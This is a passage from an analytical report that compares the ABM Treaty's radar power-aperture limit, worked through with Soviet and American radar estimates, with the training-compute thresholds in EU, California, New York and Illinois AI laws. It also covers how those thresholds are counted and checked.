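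Reflection off the Moon distorted the pulses. Most of the reflection came from an area a few miles across. If the Moon had scattered radio waves like a rough ball, echoes from its edge would have arrived more than a hundredth of a second after those from its center, smearing every pulse. But humps within the small reflecting area could still strengthen, stretch or cancel the signal. Eliot prints three pulses that differ visibly, although the radar sent each one out 800 microseconds long.

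Eliot reports a peak power of about 25 megawatts, "if correct", but gives no error range and doesn't explain the calculation. Multiplying by the pulse length gives 20,000 joules per pulse. At an assumed 50 pulses per second, the mean power would be a megawatt. Eliot gives no usable pulse rate. The only relevant caption says the pulses were 20 seconds apart, which must be a misprint because the radar scanned the sky quickly.

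The missing number hardly matters for the treaty's limit. By Podvig's dimensions, the later Hen House radars at Balkhash and Mishelevka had faces of 4,000 square meters. An antenna of that size crosses the limit at an average power of 750 watts, which takes only one 20,000-joule pulse every 27 seconds. If the estimate of peak power were ten times too high, it would take one pulse every 2.7 seconds. No radar could search for missiles while pulsing so slowly, so a working Hen House must have been far over three million watt-square-meters.

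Intercepted signals can also give the product of power and area without a photograph. A distant listener in the beam measures the radar's effective radiated power, E, which is the mean power P multiplied by the antenna's gain, 4πA / λ², where λ is the wavelength. Therefore

E = P × 4πA / λ², and so P × A = E × λ² / 4π

At a wavelength of two meters, a radar at the treaty's limit has an effective radiated power of about 9.4 million watts, and at ten centimeters about 3.8 billion. A listener can easily measure the wavelength accurately, but the strength is harder to measure because the listener has to know how much signal was lost on the way and whether the center of the beam or only its edge reached the receiver. If the estimate of strength is wrong by a factor of two, so is the estimated product of power and antenna area. This error is much larger than the 8 percent error for Dog House's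 area, but a listener could settle cases that someone with only a photograph could not, including a radar with a small antenna and a strong transmitter.

The method has two further limitations. First, the listener measures only what the radar emits at that moment, and its operators might be running it below full power. Statement F doesn't specify an averaging period, so it is unclear whether a radar that ran at half power for most of the year would have counted at half its potential. Second, the A in this equation is the area of the transmitting antenna. If the radar receives with a different antenna, the signal carries no information about the receiving antenna's size.

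### Pechora and its two antennas

Several of the largest Soviet radars used separate antennas to transmit and receive, a case that the definition in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* does not cover. For the early-warning radar at Pechora, in the north of European Russia, for example, the product of power and antenna area could depend greatly on which antenna was counted.

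American analysts found the Pechora radar under construction in 1976. CIA's *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora* (1976) describes an antenna about 340 feet wide and 260 feet high, with a large "control building" some 2,500 feet away. A CIA (1976) notice to photo interpreters, issued ten days later, calls the second structure a "radar/control building". It was probably the transmitter, because the Krasnoyarsk station, which was of the same type, had its transmitter 840 meters (about 2,750 feet) from its receiver. So an analyst in 1976 could have measured one antenna quite well without being sure that there was another.

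According to the CIA's dimensions, the structure was about 104 meters wide and 79 meters high. Podvig says the receiving antenna of this type of radar, called Daryal, measures 80 by 80 meters. The heights agree closely, and the extra width in the CIA's figure was presumably part of the building rather than the antenna.

The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that a Daryal radar consumed 50 megawatts of electricity. If it emitted the same share of that power as the station at Thule, its mean emitted power was about 3 megawatts. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because Thule is an American station of an earlier generation.

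| Area counted | Square meters | Product at 3 megawatts (watt-square-meters) |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitting antenna | 1,200 | 3.6 billion |
| Receiving antenna | 6,400 | 19 billion |
| Both | 7,600 | 23 billion |

The result varies by a factor of more than five depending on which antenna's area is used, but even the lowest figure is 1,200 times the limit. To keep the product of its power and its transmitting antenna's area under three million watt-square-meters, the radar would have had to emit less than a twenty-thousandth of the electrical power it drew. Pechora was still lawful because it was an early-warning radar on the edge of the country.

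Counting the receiving antenna's area fits the rule's purpose better, although the wording slightly favors counting the transmitting antenna's. The word "emitted" suggests the transmitting antenna, whose area is also the one a listener can infer from the signal. But the search equation uses the receiving antenna's area, so a designer could have exploited a rule that counted the transmitting antenna's. For example, a phased-array radar with a mean power of 100 kilowatts, a transmitting antenna of 10 square meters and a receiving antenna of 50 square meters would count as one million watt-square-meters, although it could search as well as a single-antenna radar of five million.

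Some radars made the definition even harder to apply. Each side of Don-2N, the pyramid north of Moscow, had a round array that the CIA analysts thought was for receiving, a rectangular one that was probably for transmitting, and next to it a smaller rectangle of unknown purpose. At Olenegorsk, according to the CIA (1984), the Soviets had built a large new receiving antenna with no transmitter. Its product was zero by itself, since it emitted nothing. It presumably worked with the transmitter of the Hen House radar already there, which would mean multiplying the power of one radar by the antenna area of another.

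### Estimates from public information

Since the treaty lapsed in 2002, outside analysts have kept estimating the potential of Russian radars from public photographs and figures. For example, early photographs of the first Voronezh radar, which Russia built near Saint Petersburg in the mid-2000s to replace older stations, suggested an antenna of about 10 by 30 meters. *Kommersant* put the radar's electricity use at 0.7 megawatts, compared with 2 megawatts for Dnepr, a late version of Hen House.

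With an antenna area of 300 square meters, the radar would exceed the old limit if its mean emitted power were above 10 kilowatts, or 1.4 percent of its electrical supply. If it emitted the same share of its supply as Thule, its mean power was between 42 and 48 kilowatts and its power-area product was about 13 million watt-square-meters. That share may be too low for a newer design with more efficient electronics. At 30 percent the product would be 63 million, and at 1 percent it would be 2.1 million, which the treaty would have allowed. The radar was probably over the old limit, but the plausible values for its product span a factor of thirty.

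Nearly all of this uncertainty is in the power. Commercial satellite companies now sell pictures that show details half a meter across, and an analyst who misjudged both dimensions of the antenna by that much would get its area wrong by about 7 percent.

Comparisons between two radars have the same problem. One outside analyst, working from the same photographs and electricity figures, thought the Voronezh radar probably had about 1/40 of Daryal's potential. If both radars emit the same share of their electricity, the figures above give a ratio of roughly 1/290 using Daryal's transmitting antenna, or 1/1,500 using its receiving antenna. For the ratio to be 1/40, Voronezh would have to emit a share at least seven times as large as Daryal's. That is possible, but a photograph of the antenna could not confirm it.

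## What the product does not measure, and how later radars exposed it

Even exact figures for a radar's power and antenna area would have shown only how well it could search. A missile defense must also track targets accurately enough to bring an interceptor close to them. Tracking depends much more on antenna area than on power, and it also depends heavily on wavelength, which cancels out of the search equation.

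### Tracking

In his 1970 article on the Safeguard radars, Johnson gave a separate relation for tracking:

track accuracy ∼ P·A²·G·σ / (λ²·T)

P, A, σ and T mean the same as in the search equation, G is the gain of the transmitting antenna, and λ is the wavelength.

Johnson stated the relation without deriving it, but the derivation is short. Once an object's rough position is known, a radar can hold its beam there. The gain, which cancels out in a search, then stays in the equation, and the ratio of echo to noise is proportional to P·G·A·σ / T. The radar can measure the object's direction to within a fraction of the beam's width, and that fraction is inversely proportional to the square root of the echo-to-noise ratio. The beam's width is roughly λ divided by the width of the antenna. The inverse square of the angular error is therefore proportional to the echo-to-noise ratio times A / λ²,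 which is Johnson's expression. A radar that scores 100 times higher has an angular error one-tenth as large.

When one antenna both transmits and receives, G equals 4πA / λ², and the relation becomes

track accuracy ∼ P·A³·σ / (λ⁴·T)

Doubling the power doubles the score, while doubling the area multiplies it by eight. Statement F counted the two changes as equal and ignored wavelength altogether. Two radars exactly at the treaty's limit can therefore differ greatly:

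| | Small radar | Large radar |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna area | 13.2 square meters | 900 square meters |
| Mean power | 227 kilowatts | 3.3 kilowatts |
| Power-aperture product | 3 million | 3 million |
| Wavelength | 0.1 meters | 2 meters |
| Gain | about 16,600 | about 2,800 |
| Beam width | about 1.4 degrees | about 3.8 degrees |

The small radar has an antenna the size of one face of the MSR. If a target reflects equally well at both wavelengths, the small radar's higher gain makes the echo 5.9 times as strong, while the MSR's beam covers 5.9 times as much sky. Multiplying these two factors gives the small radar a score about 34 times as high.

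However, warheads may not reflect equally at both wavelengths. According to Johnson, the cross-section of a cone seen nose-on, roughly as a radar sees an approaching warhead, grows with the square of the wavelength. The target would then be 400 times as reflective at the large radar's wavelength, and the small radar would score about 12 times worse, with errors 3.4 times as large.

A factor of 400 is probably too generous to the large radar. Johnson recommended long wavelengths only while they stay shorter than the target, and two meters is about the length of a warhead. Reflection falls off steeply at wavelengths longer than the target. The rule also does not hold for a large sphere, whose cross-section is the same at both wavelengths, or for a cone seen from the side. Lewis and Postol (2012), in *Estimating the Range of an Aegis Radar against a Missile Warhead Target*, assumed something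 in between, a warhead three times as reflective at 9 centimeters as at 3. If reflection grew in proportion to wavelength up to two meters, the small radar would score 1.7 times better. Which radar tracks better therefore depends on the shape of the attacker's warhead and cannot be determined by measuring the radars alone.

Johnson wrote that Safeguard's engineers replaced the two antennas of the original PAR design with a single shared one because a larger transmitting antenna let the radar track more objects, and because one building cost less than the structures for two antennas.

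### Dividing the sky

The three-million limit applied to each radar separately, and Statement F did not restrict how many radars a country could build within it. In the search equation, range depends on the product divided by the solid angle searched, so ten three-million radars could together replace the 30-million radar in the earlier example, with each searching a tenth of the solid angle.

Dividing the work among several radars costs money. Each radar needs a building, a power supply, computers and a crew, and the MSR showed that a smaller antenna does not make the building much smaller. The radars also need communications lines, which in the full Safeguard plan would have connected all nineteen radars to a control center at Colorado Springs.

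The links have to carry more than warnings, because when an object crosses from one radar's sector into the next, the second radar must find it from the first one's report. Errors in the report, and any misalignment between the two radars, determine the volume of sky the second must search. Payne, Blagovolin and colleagues (1994) warned in *Proliferation, Potential TMD Roles, Demarcation and ABM Treaty Compatibility*, a study for the Pentagon's missile-defense office, that this volume can be too large for the report to be any use. In a crowd of warheads and decoys, the second radar might also pick up the wrong object.

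Replacing the large radar with ten small ones hurts tracking more than searching. Suppose each small radar has the same wavelength as the large one and about a third of its power and antenna area. On any one target, a small radar scores 100 times lower. If the targets are spread evenly, each radar tracks only a tenth of them and can spend ten times as long on each, but its errors are still about three times as large. If the whole attack comes through one sector, the errors there are ten times as large. A designer could avoid this loss by giving each radar a full-sized antenna and a tenth of the power, but would have to pay for ten large antennas.

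But a nationwide defense needs several sites anyway. Gronlund and Lewis pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *How a Limited National Missile Defense Would Impact the ABM Treaty* (1999) that the Earth's curvature hides many possible attack paths from any one site. The full Safeguard plan had twelve MSRs for a similar reason, and Statement F would have let a country build twelve equally strong air-traffic radars. The other side could still have objected that these radars formed a base for a defense, but the dispute would again have been about their purpose.

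### Two American radars below the limit

The United States later built missile-defense radars with products well under three million. They were meant for defense against theater missiles, which have shorter ranges than the strategic missiles the treaty addressed, and not for getting around the treaty. The Navy designed one of them, the SPY-1 on its Aegis ships, for air defense and later adapted many of the ships to intercept missiles. The other is the radar of the Army's Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), which aircraft can carry to wherever it is needed.

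Mostly Missile Defense's *The Aegis SPY-1 Radar* (2012), by George Lewis of Cornell University, gives the area of one SPY-1 antenna face as about 12 square meters and collects published figures for the transmitter's power. The THAAD radar has no central transmitter. Its face holds 25,344 modules that each send and receive, so its power is the power of one module times the number of modules. In Mostly Missile Defense's *Power of X-Band Radars* (2012), Lewis estimated that each 1990s module emitted 6 watts at peak and was on for a fifth of the time, for an average of 1.2 watts. No official figure was public for the production model, the TPY-2, so he inferred 3.2 watts per module from the state of the art.

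| Radar | Area of one face (square meters) | Mean power (kilowatts) | Product (watt-square-meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY-1A | 12 | 32 | 384,000 |
| SPY-1B and SPY-1D | 12 | 58 | 696,000 |
| SPY-1D(V), from 2005 | 12 | 77 | 924,000 |
| THAAD radar, 1990s version | 9.2 | 30 | 280,000 |
| THAAD radar, production version (TPY-2) | 9.2 | 81 | 745,000 |

The SPY-1 figures use power at the transmitter, some of which is lost on the way to the antenna. The Defense Science Board's *Contributions of Space Based Radar to Missile Defense* (2004) gives an official figure of 485,000 for the radiated power-aperture product of Aegis. That measure is closer to the treaty's definition, which uses emitted power. The result also depends on how many faces are counted. On a destroyer, one transmitter serves four faces. Counting all four would raise the SPY-1D to about 2.8 million and the SPY-1D(V) to 3.7 million,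 putting the SPY-1D(V) over the limit.

Raytheon increased the THAAD radar's power by an estimated factor of 2.7 between its two versions without enlarging the antenna, so a photograph of the antenna's face would not have shown the change.

Lewis and Postol's calculation shows how little the product determines once a radar knows where to look. They let each radar hold its beam on one spot for a tenth of a second and calculated how far away it could detect a warhead there:

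| | SPY-1D(V) | TPY-2 | Effect on the fourth power of TPY-2's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-aperture product | 924,000 | 745,000 | × 0.81 |
| Gain | 14,600 | 103,000 | × 7.1 |
| Warhead's cross-section (square meters) | 0.03 | 0.01 | × 0.33 |
| Noise temperature (kelvin) | 800 | 400 | × 2.0 |
| Loss factor | 10 | 6.3 | × 1.6 |
| Detection range (kilometers) | 550 | 870 | |

The TPY-2 has a smaller product than the SPY-1, but its range is almost 60 percent longer. Most of this advantage comes from its higher gain, which it gets by using a wavelength of 3 centimeters instead of the SPY-1's 9. Lower noise and losses alone add a third to its range. Noise and losses made almost no difference in O'Donnell's two examples, so those examples understated how much good engineering can extend a radar's range without changing the product.

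If the two radars had to search the same region in the same time, the gain would cancel out. With the other values unchanged, the TPY-2's range would be about 4 percent shorter than the SPY-1's. So when these radars are searching, the treaty's measure works about as well as the search equation predicts.

The ranges are estimates and are probably too long. The only public figure Lewis and Postol found for the SPY-1 is that it can track an object the size of a golf ball at more than 165 kilometers. For a warhead, that scales to 310 kilometers, compared with the estimated 550. They thought the difference came mainly from the estimate's assumption that the radar can devote a tenth of a second to one warhead, which is a large share of a busy radar's time. The treaty's definition also did not cover how an operator divides that time.

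### Processing, decoys and satellites

A radar's capability also depends on its computers. A radar gets the most from a long look at one spot by adding up the echoes of many pulses in step with each other. According to Payne and colleagues, the SPY-1 did not add echoes in step, so it gained little when another sensor told it where to look. A new processor could change this without a larger antenna or transmitter.

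Processing also affects how much detail a radar can detect. The smallest difference in distance it can resolve is about the speed of light divided by twice its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it uses. Early descriptions of Aegis gave a bandwidth of 40 megahertz, which means a resolution of just under four meters, longer than a typical warhead. Mostly Missile Defense concluded that the Navy had later increased the bandwidth, perhaps to as much as 400 megahertz, and that the radar could probably resolve half a meter to a meter. A missile-defense processor added to the ships could form two-dimensional images of targets.

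Detail matters because an attacker can release decoys along with the warhead. Above the atmosphere, light decoys and heavy warheads follow the same path, so a radar cannot tell them apart by path alone, however accurately it tracks them. In 1999 the United States was planning to use its five early-warning radars in a national missile defense. Gronlund and Lewis expected them to be very poor at telling warheads from decoys even after an upgrade. The Pentagon therefore planned to add new radars at the TPY-2's wavelength. An early-warning radar could have a far larger product than a TPY-2 and still be worse at identifying the warhead.

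The same plan included about 24 satellites with infrared sensors that would track missiles accurately enough to guide an interceptor. Because these satellites detect heat instead of emitting radio waves, they have no power-aperture product, yet they could do part of a radar's work. The treaty dealt with this by banning space-based ABM components. In Agreed Statement D, the parties also promised to discuss any new technology that could replace an ABM radar before deploying it.

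### The dispute over theater defenses

The treaty permitted defenses against theater missiles, but Article VI did not say how capable they could be before they counted as defenses against strategic missiles. By the end of 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed to Russia that a system count as an ABM system only if its owner had tested it against a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. A Chinese missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers reached about that speed, and intercontinental missiles reach about 7 kilometers per second.

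Lisbeth Gronlund, George Lewis, Theodore Postol and David Wright attacked the proposal in *Highly Capable Theater Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (1994). Wright set out the technical case in Physics and Society's *Symposium on Theater Ballistic Missiles* (1994), where he presented an analysis of how large an area a system like THAAD could defend. The analysis assumes a radar with a product of 500,000 watt-square-meters, a sixth of the treaty's limit, an interceptor that reaches 2.6 kilometers per second, and a warhead with a radar cross-section of 0.005 square meters.

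If the defenders knew only where the attacking missile had been launched, the area they could defend against a strategic missile was somewhat smaller than against a theater missile, but still much larger than a big city. If data from early-warning radars showed where to point the THAAD radar, the area grew to roughly 700 by 1,200 kilometers, because a radar that has to search less sky can detect targets farther away with the same product. The treaty allowed early-warning radars to pass on such data.

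Payne and colleagues replied that September that the calculated areas were misleading because they depended on many things that nobody controlled. In their example, a radar detects a theater warhead at 1,000 kilometers, the defenders launch an interceptor 15 seconds later, and the interceptor, flying at 3 kilometers per second, meets the warhead 345 kilometers away. The same radar detects a strategic warhead, which is faster, at only 400 kilometers, and the interceptor meets it 90 kilometers away.

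Most of that difference comes from the assumed detection ranges. If the radar had detected the strategic warhead at 1,000 kilometers too, the same arithmetic would put the interception about 270 kilometers away. Because of the fourth root, cutting the range from 1,000 to 400 kilometers requires a target with about 1/39 of the cross-section. The assumption has some basis, since modern strategic warheads are harder to detect than many theater missiles, but it makes the example a poor test of the 5-kilometer line itself. The two sides disagreed mainly about how reflective the warhead would be and how much help the radar would get from other sensors, neither of which depends on the radar's power or antenna area.

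Payne and colleagues agreed that the product was a poor guide. They wrote that the SPY-1's product was slightly larger than the THAAD radar's, although the THAAD radar could detect targets two or three times as far away. They used this comparison to argue that a more powerful radar does not necessarily make an ABM system, but it equally supports the argument that a radar far below the limit can be part of one.

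Payne and colleagues also said that nuclear explosions could blind THAAD's radars and that THAAD could hardly defend itself against a modern strategic missile, let alone the United States against a Russian attack. Their argument is persuasive for a large attack. Wright's concern was more that Russian planners would assume the worst and keep more missiles, whether or not the defense would really work. He pointed out that in the 1991 Gulf War the United States had used its Patriot interceptors against missiles with twice the range of any they had been tested against, because it had nothing else. Payne and colleagues did not dispute that THAAD could protect some ground against some modern strategic missiles, so the critics had the better case on the narrow question of whether such a system had any strategic capability.

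Payne and colleagues also accused some critics of inconsistency, since those critics had earlier dismissed worries about upgraded Soviet air-defense systems because nobody had shown that the Soviets had tested them against strategic missiles.

### The 1997 agreements

Russia wanted tighter limits than the United States did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), Russia proposed restricting the speed of interceptors, the number and location of theater defenses, and the power of their radars. It later asked for a ban on tracking and guidance satellites. The United States refused most of this. It wanted to keep the Navy's planned interceptor, which would fly at about 4.5 kilometers per second, and it accepted no limits on sensors in space.

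The two countries, together with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed the result in New York on 26 September 1997. The Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* reprints the texts. They draw the line by speed and range:

| | Interceptor up to 3 km per second | Faster interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest-range target allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
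| Status if tests stay within these limits | complies with the treaty | each country judges for itself |
| Interceptors in space | not covered | banned |

The first column applied to radars as well as missiles. If a radar took part only in tests that stayed within the limits, the parties would treat it as unable to counter strategic missiles, whatever its power or antenna area. THAAD's interceptor was slow enough to qualify. For faster systems, the parties added that defenses must not "pose a realistic threat" to another party's strategic nuclear force, but they did not say how to judge this. Gronlund and Lewis thought this left the legality of the Navy's system unclear.

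The agreements set no limit on a radar's power-aperture product, but the 1972 definition of "potential" reappeared in an accompanying agreement on exchanging information. For THAAD, the Navy's system and the Russian-designed S-300V, each owner would declare the radar's frequency band and a value that its potential did not exceed. Because this value was only a ceiling, a country could have declared three million for a radar with a potential of 700,000. Including the frequency band was useful because wavelength strongly affects tracking. The declarations would have been confidential.

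A limit on test speed has one practical advantage over a limit on radar power, because other countries can watch the test. But the line depended on what an owner had tested rather than on what the system could do, which was what the critics had objected to. American officials argued that the Navy's system could not intercept long-range missiles while it relied on the ships' own radars, and could do so only once the tracking satellites were in orbit. Gronlund and Lewis cited a report in which the Pentagon acknowledged that the planned national-defense radars could support the Navy's interceptors equally well. On either account, data from elsewhere could turn a theater defense into a strategic one without any change to the ships' SPY-1 radars.

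President Clinton had still not sent the agreements to the Senate in April 2000, and they never took effect before the treaty lapsed.

### Missile-defense radars since the treaty

By Lewis's 2012 estimates, the TPY-2 and the SPY-1D(V) would each have been under a third of the old limit, counting a single face. The TPY-2 would reach the limit only if its modules averaged about 13 watts each, four times his estimate. Manufacturers were then developing more powerful gallium nitride modules, so newer radars may be closer to the limit.

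Lewis counted 29 U.S. Navy ships with missile-defense upgrades in 2012. At 696,000 watt-square-meters each, their radars add up to about 20 million, nearly seven times the treaty's limit for a single radar. The sum overstates what the radars could do together, since the ships are scattered around the world and have other work. Payne and colleagues similarly argued in 1994 that ships likely to be abroad in a crisis were a poor basis for defending the United States.

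Larger radars are still useful. The United States uses the Sea-Based X-band radar in its national missile defense. Lewis estimates the radar's mean power at about 91 kilowatts, so an antenna of 33 square meters would bring it to three million watt-square-meters. The Navy has also developed a successor to the SPY-1, the SPY-6. Seapower's *With SPY-6, Navy Has Radar to Match the Range of Its Missiles* reports that the new radar lets Aegis ships engage targets at the maximum range of their SM-3 interceptors.

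## How AI training-compute thresholds are set, counted and checked

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written AI rules that resemble the radar limit. The rules attach legal duties to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds a threshold. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois chose 10²⁶. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The state laws also count operations on whole numbers.

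### Two ways to estimate the total

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers train it on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backward to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total, C, is therefore roughly

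C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for AI developers. It applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them each time, and P should then be the number in use. A dense model with a trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens.

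The Commission's other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve, which is below 100 percent because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 percent utilization. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so they would reach 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. They would pass the European threshold in less than three days. The assumed peak speed is realistic, since it is close to the 989 trillion operations per second that the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip. The Commission calculates that 370,000 hours on such chips at 50 percent utilization come to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

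Compute appeals to regulators largely because a developer knows all of these quantities, at least roughly. The Commission also likes that compute combines a model's size and amount of training data in one number, so neither needs a separate threshold. The ABM negotiators gained the same advantage by multiplying power by area. The Commission does call compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

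It accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 10.4 × 10²⁴, and the top of that range is over the European threshold.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". These include any model with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the guidelines ask them to estimate the total before the main training run starts.

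Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, but the consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

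California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. According to a California State Assembly analysis, every developer above the threshold must publish a high-level report on its models, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

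New York changed its definition of a frontier model before its law was due to take effect. The original RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required both more than 10²⁶ operations and a computing cost of more than $100 million at market prices. The training run in the example above uses about 69 million chip-hours, so it would have met the cost condition only if a chip rented for more than $1.44 an hour. As computing became cheaper, the original law would have covered fewer models of the same size. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost condition and defines a frontier model almost exactly as California does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

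The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same threshold and the same rule for adding up later training. It also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. The act was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
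|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | takes effect on 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 |

The figure of 10²⁶ predates all three state laws. The states probably took it from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report the training of larger models to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

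### What goes into the count

Statement F did not specify which antenna's area to multiply by the power, and for some Soviet radars the choice changed the result by a factor of five. Measuring training compute involves a similar problem of deciding what to count, because a developer uses its chips for many things besides the main training run.

The EU's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate all 100.

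Generating synthetic data can account for most of the total compute. Suppose a developer trains a model entirely on text from a generator of the same size and keeps one token in ten. For each token kept, training takes 6 operations per parameter, and generating ten tokens takes about 2 operations per parameter each, or 20 in all. The total is about 26, more than four times the figure for training alone.

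The guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Read literally, this exemption would let the developer in the example cut its count from 26 to 6 by publishing the data, although few companies would want to give it to their competitors. The guidelines also exempt model evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model, which a second, often smaller, model learns to imitate in a technique called distillation. A developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a parent and a small fraction of that to train the imitator, and only the fraction would count toward the imitator's total.

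The state laws are much less detailed. Their definitions don't mention synthetic data or distillation, so the same model could total 26 units under the EU's rules and 6 under California's.

It is also unclear whether a company that modifies another's model must count the original training compute as its own. The New York and Illinois definitions add the original training run to any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a company that slightly fine-tunes someone else's model, originally trained with 10²⁶ operations, has itself produced a frontier model. Under the EU's more practical test, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For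 a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations of new training.

The Commission could settle its counting rules by publishing an annex, and it can change them when techniques change. Washington and Moscow had to agree with each other to clarify theirs, and they never settled the question of the two antennas.

### A ban and a trigger

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses nuclear arms control as a case study for AI agreements. It describes difficulties the two share, such as protecting sensitive information and tracking items with both civilian and military uses across a whole country. This report's comparison with the radar limit does not come from that study.

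The radar limit was a ban with exceptions, whereas a company may still train and sell a model above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations but has to report on it and manage its risks. New York comes closest to a ban. From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement, but the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. (The engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315, which predates the final text, has a similar rule.) The EU can go further in individual cases. Its AI Office can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

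A badly chosen threshold does less damage here than it would in a ban, because crossing it only triggers duties. If it is too low, the developers of some harmless models have extra paperwork, whereas an air-traffic radar over the treaty's limit would have been illegal however harmless it was. The drawback is that these laws don't limit how much compute anyone may use.

The AI rules also handle unfinished projects better, which Statement F left open. The New York law covers a developer that has started training and intends to pass the threshold, and the EU requires a developer to give notice as soon as it knows it will pass the threshold.

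The treaty's figure had to be acceptable to both countries it would restrict, and they based it on an existing radar, the MSR. A legislature doesn't need the consent of the companies it regulates, but it still has to choose a number. The Commission likewise looked at existing models to set its lower threshold, 10²³, which is a first test of whether a model is general-purpose. It estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters and got results between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³. It had first proposed a different value, but changed it after deciding that several of its original examples, small research models from universities and nonprofits, were unrepresentative.

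Governments also bargained over the EU's AI threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.

The treaty exempted radars for tracking spacecraft and for verification, which gave the Soviet Union a cover story for Krasnoyarsk. The AI laws mostly avoid such exceptions by covering only models that can do a wide range of tasks. A model trained only to forecast weather or play chess falls outside the EU rules even if its compute is far above 10²³. A model's range of tasks is easier to check than a radar's purpose, because anyone with access to the model can give it different tasks, whereas photographs could not show what a radar's operators meant to track. The AI Act's definition does exclude models that a developer uses only for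 research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. That exemption depends on who does the training, which is also fairly easy to establish.

All four AI laws include a process for revisiting their thresholds. The ABM Treaty's figure was still three million when the treaty lapsed after thirty years, and changing it would have required the consent of both sides. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a binding measure made under powers the AI Act gives it. The Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In the states, officials can only recommend changes. California's technology department must assess every year whether the definition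 still fits, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York's office will include any recommended updates in a yearly report from 2028, and Illinois will do the same from 2029.

An easier procedure has not led to a quick revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, it said, but the Commission had not committed to one.

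### A standing property and a running total

The radar product is a property of the radar itself. An analyst who missed a radar on one satellite pass could photograph it on the next, and its antenna would still be the same size years later. Training compute is a total that builds up over weeks or months. Once training ends, the chips are used for something else, and an analyst can't tell from the building what they did before.

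The data center in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A satellite picture would not show whether its owner used them to train one model, to train twelve models with just over 10²⁶ operations each, or to answer customers' questions without training anything.

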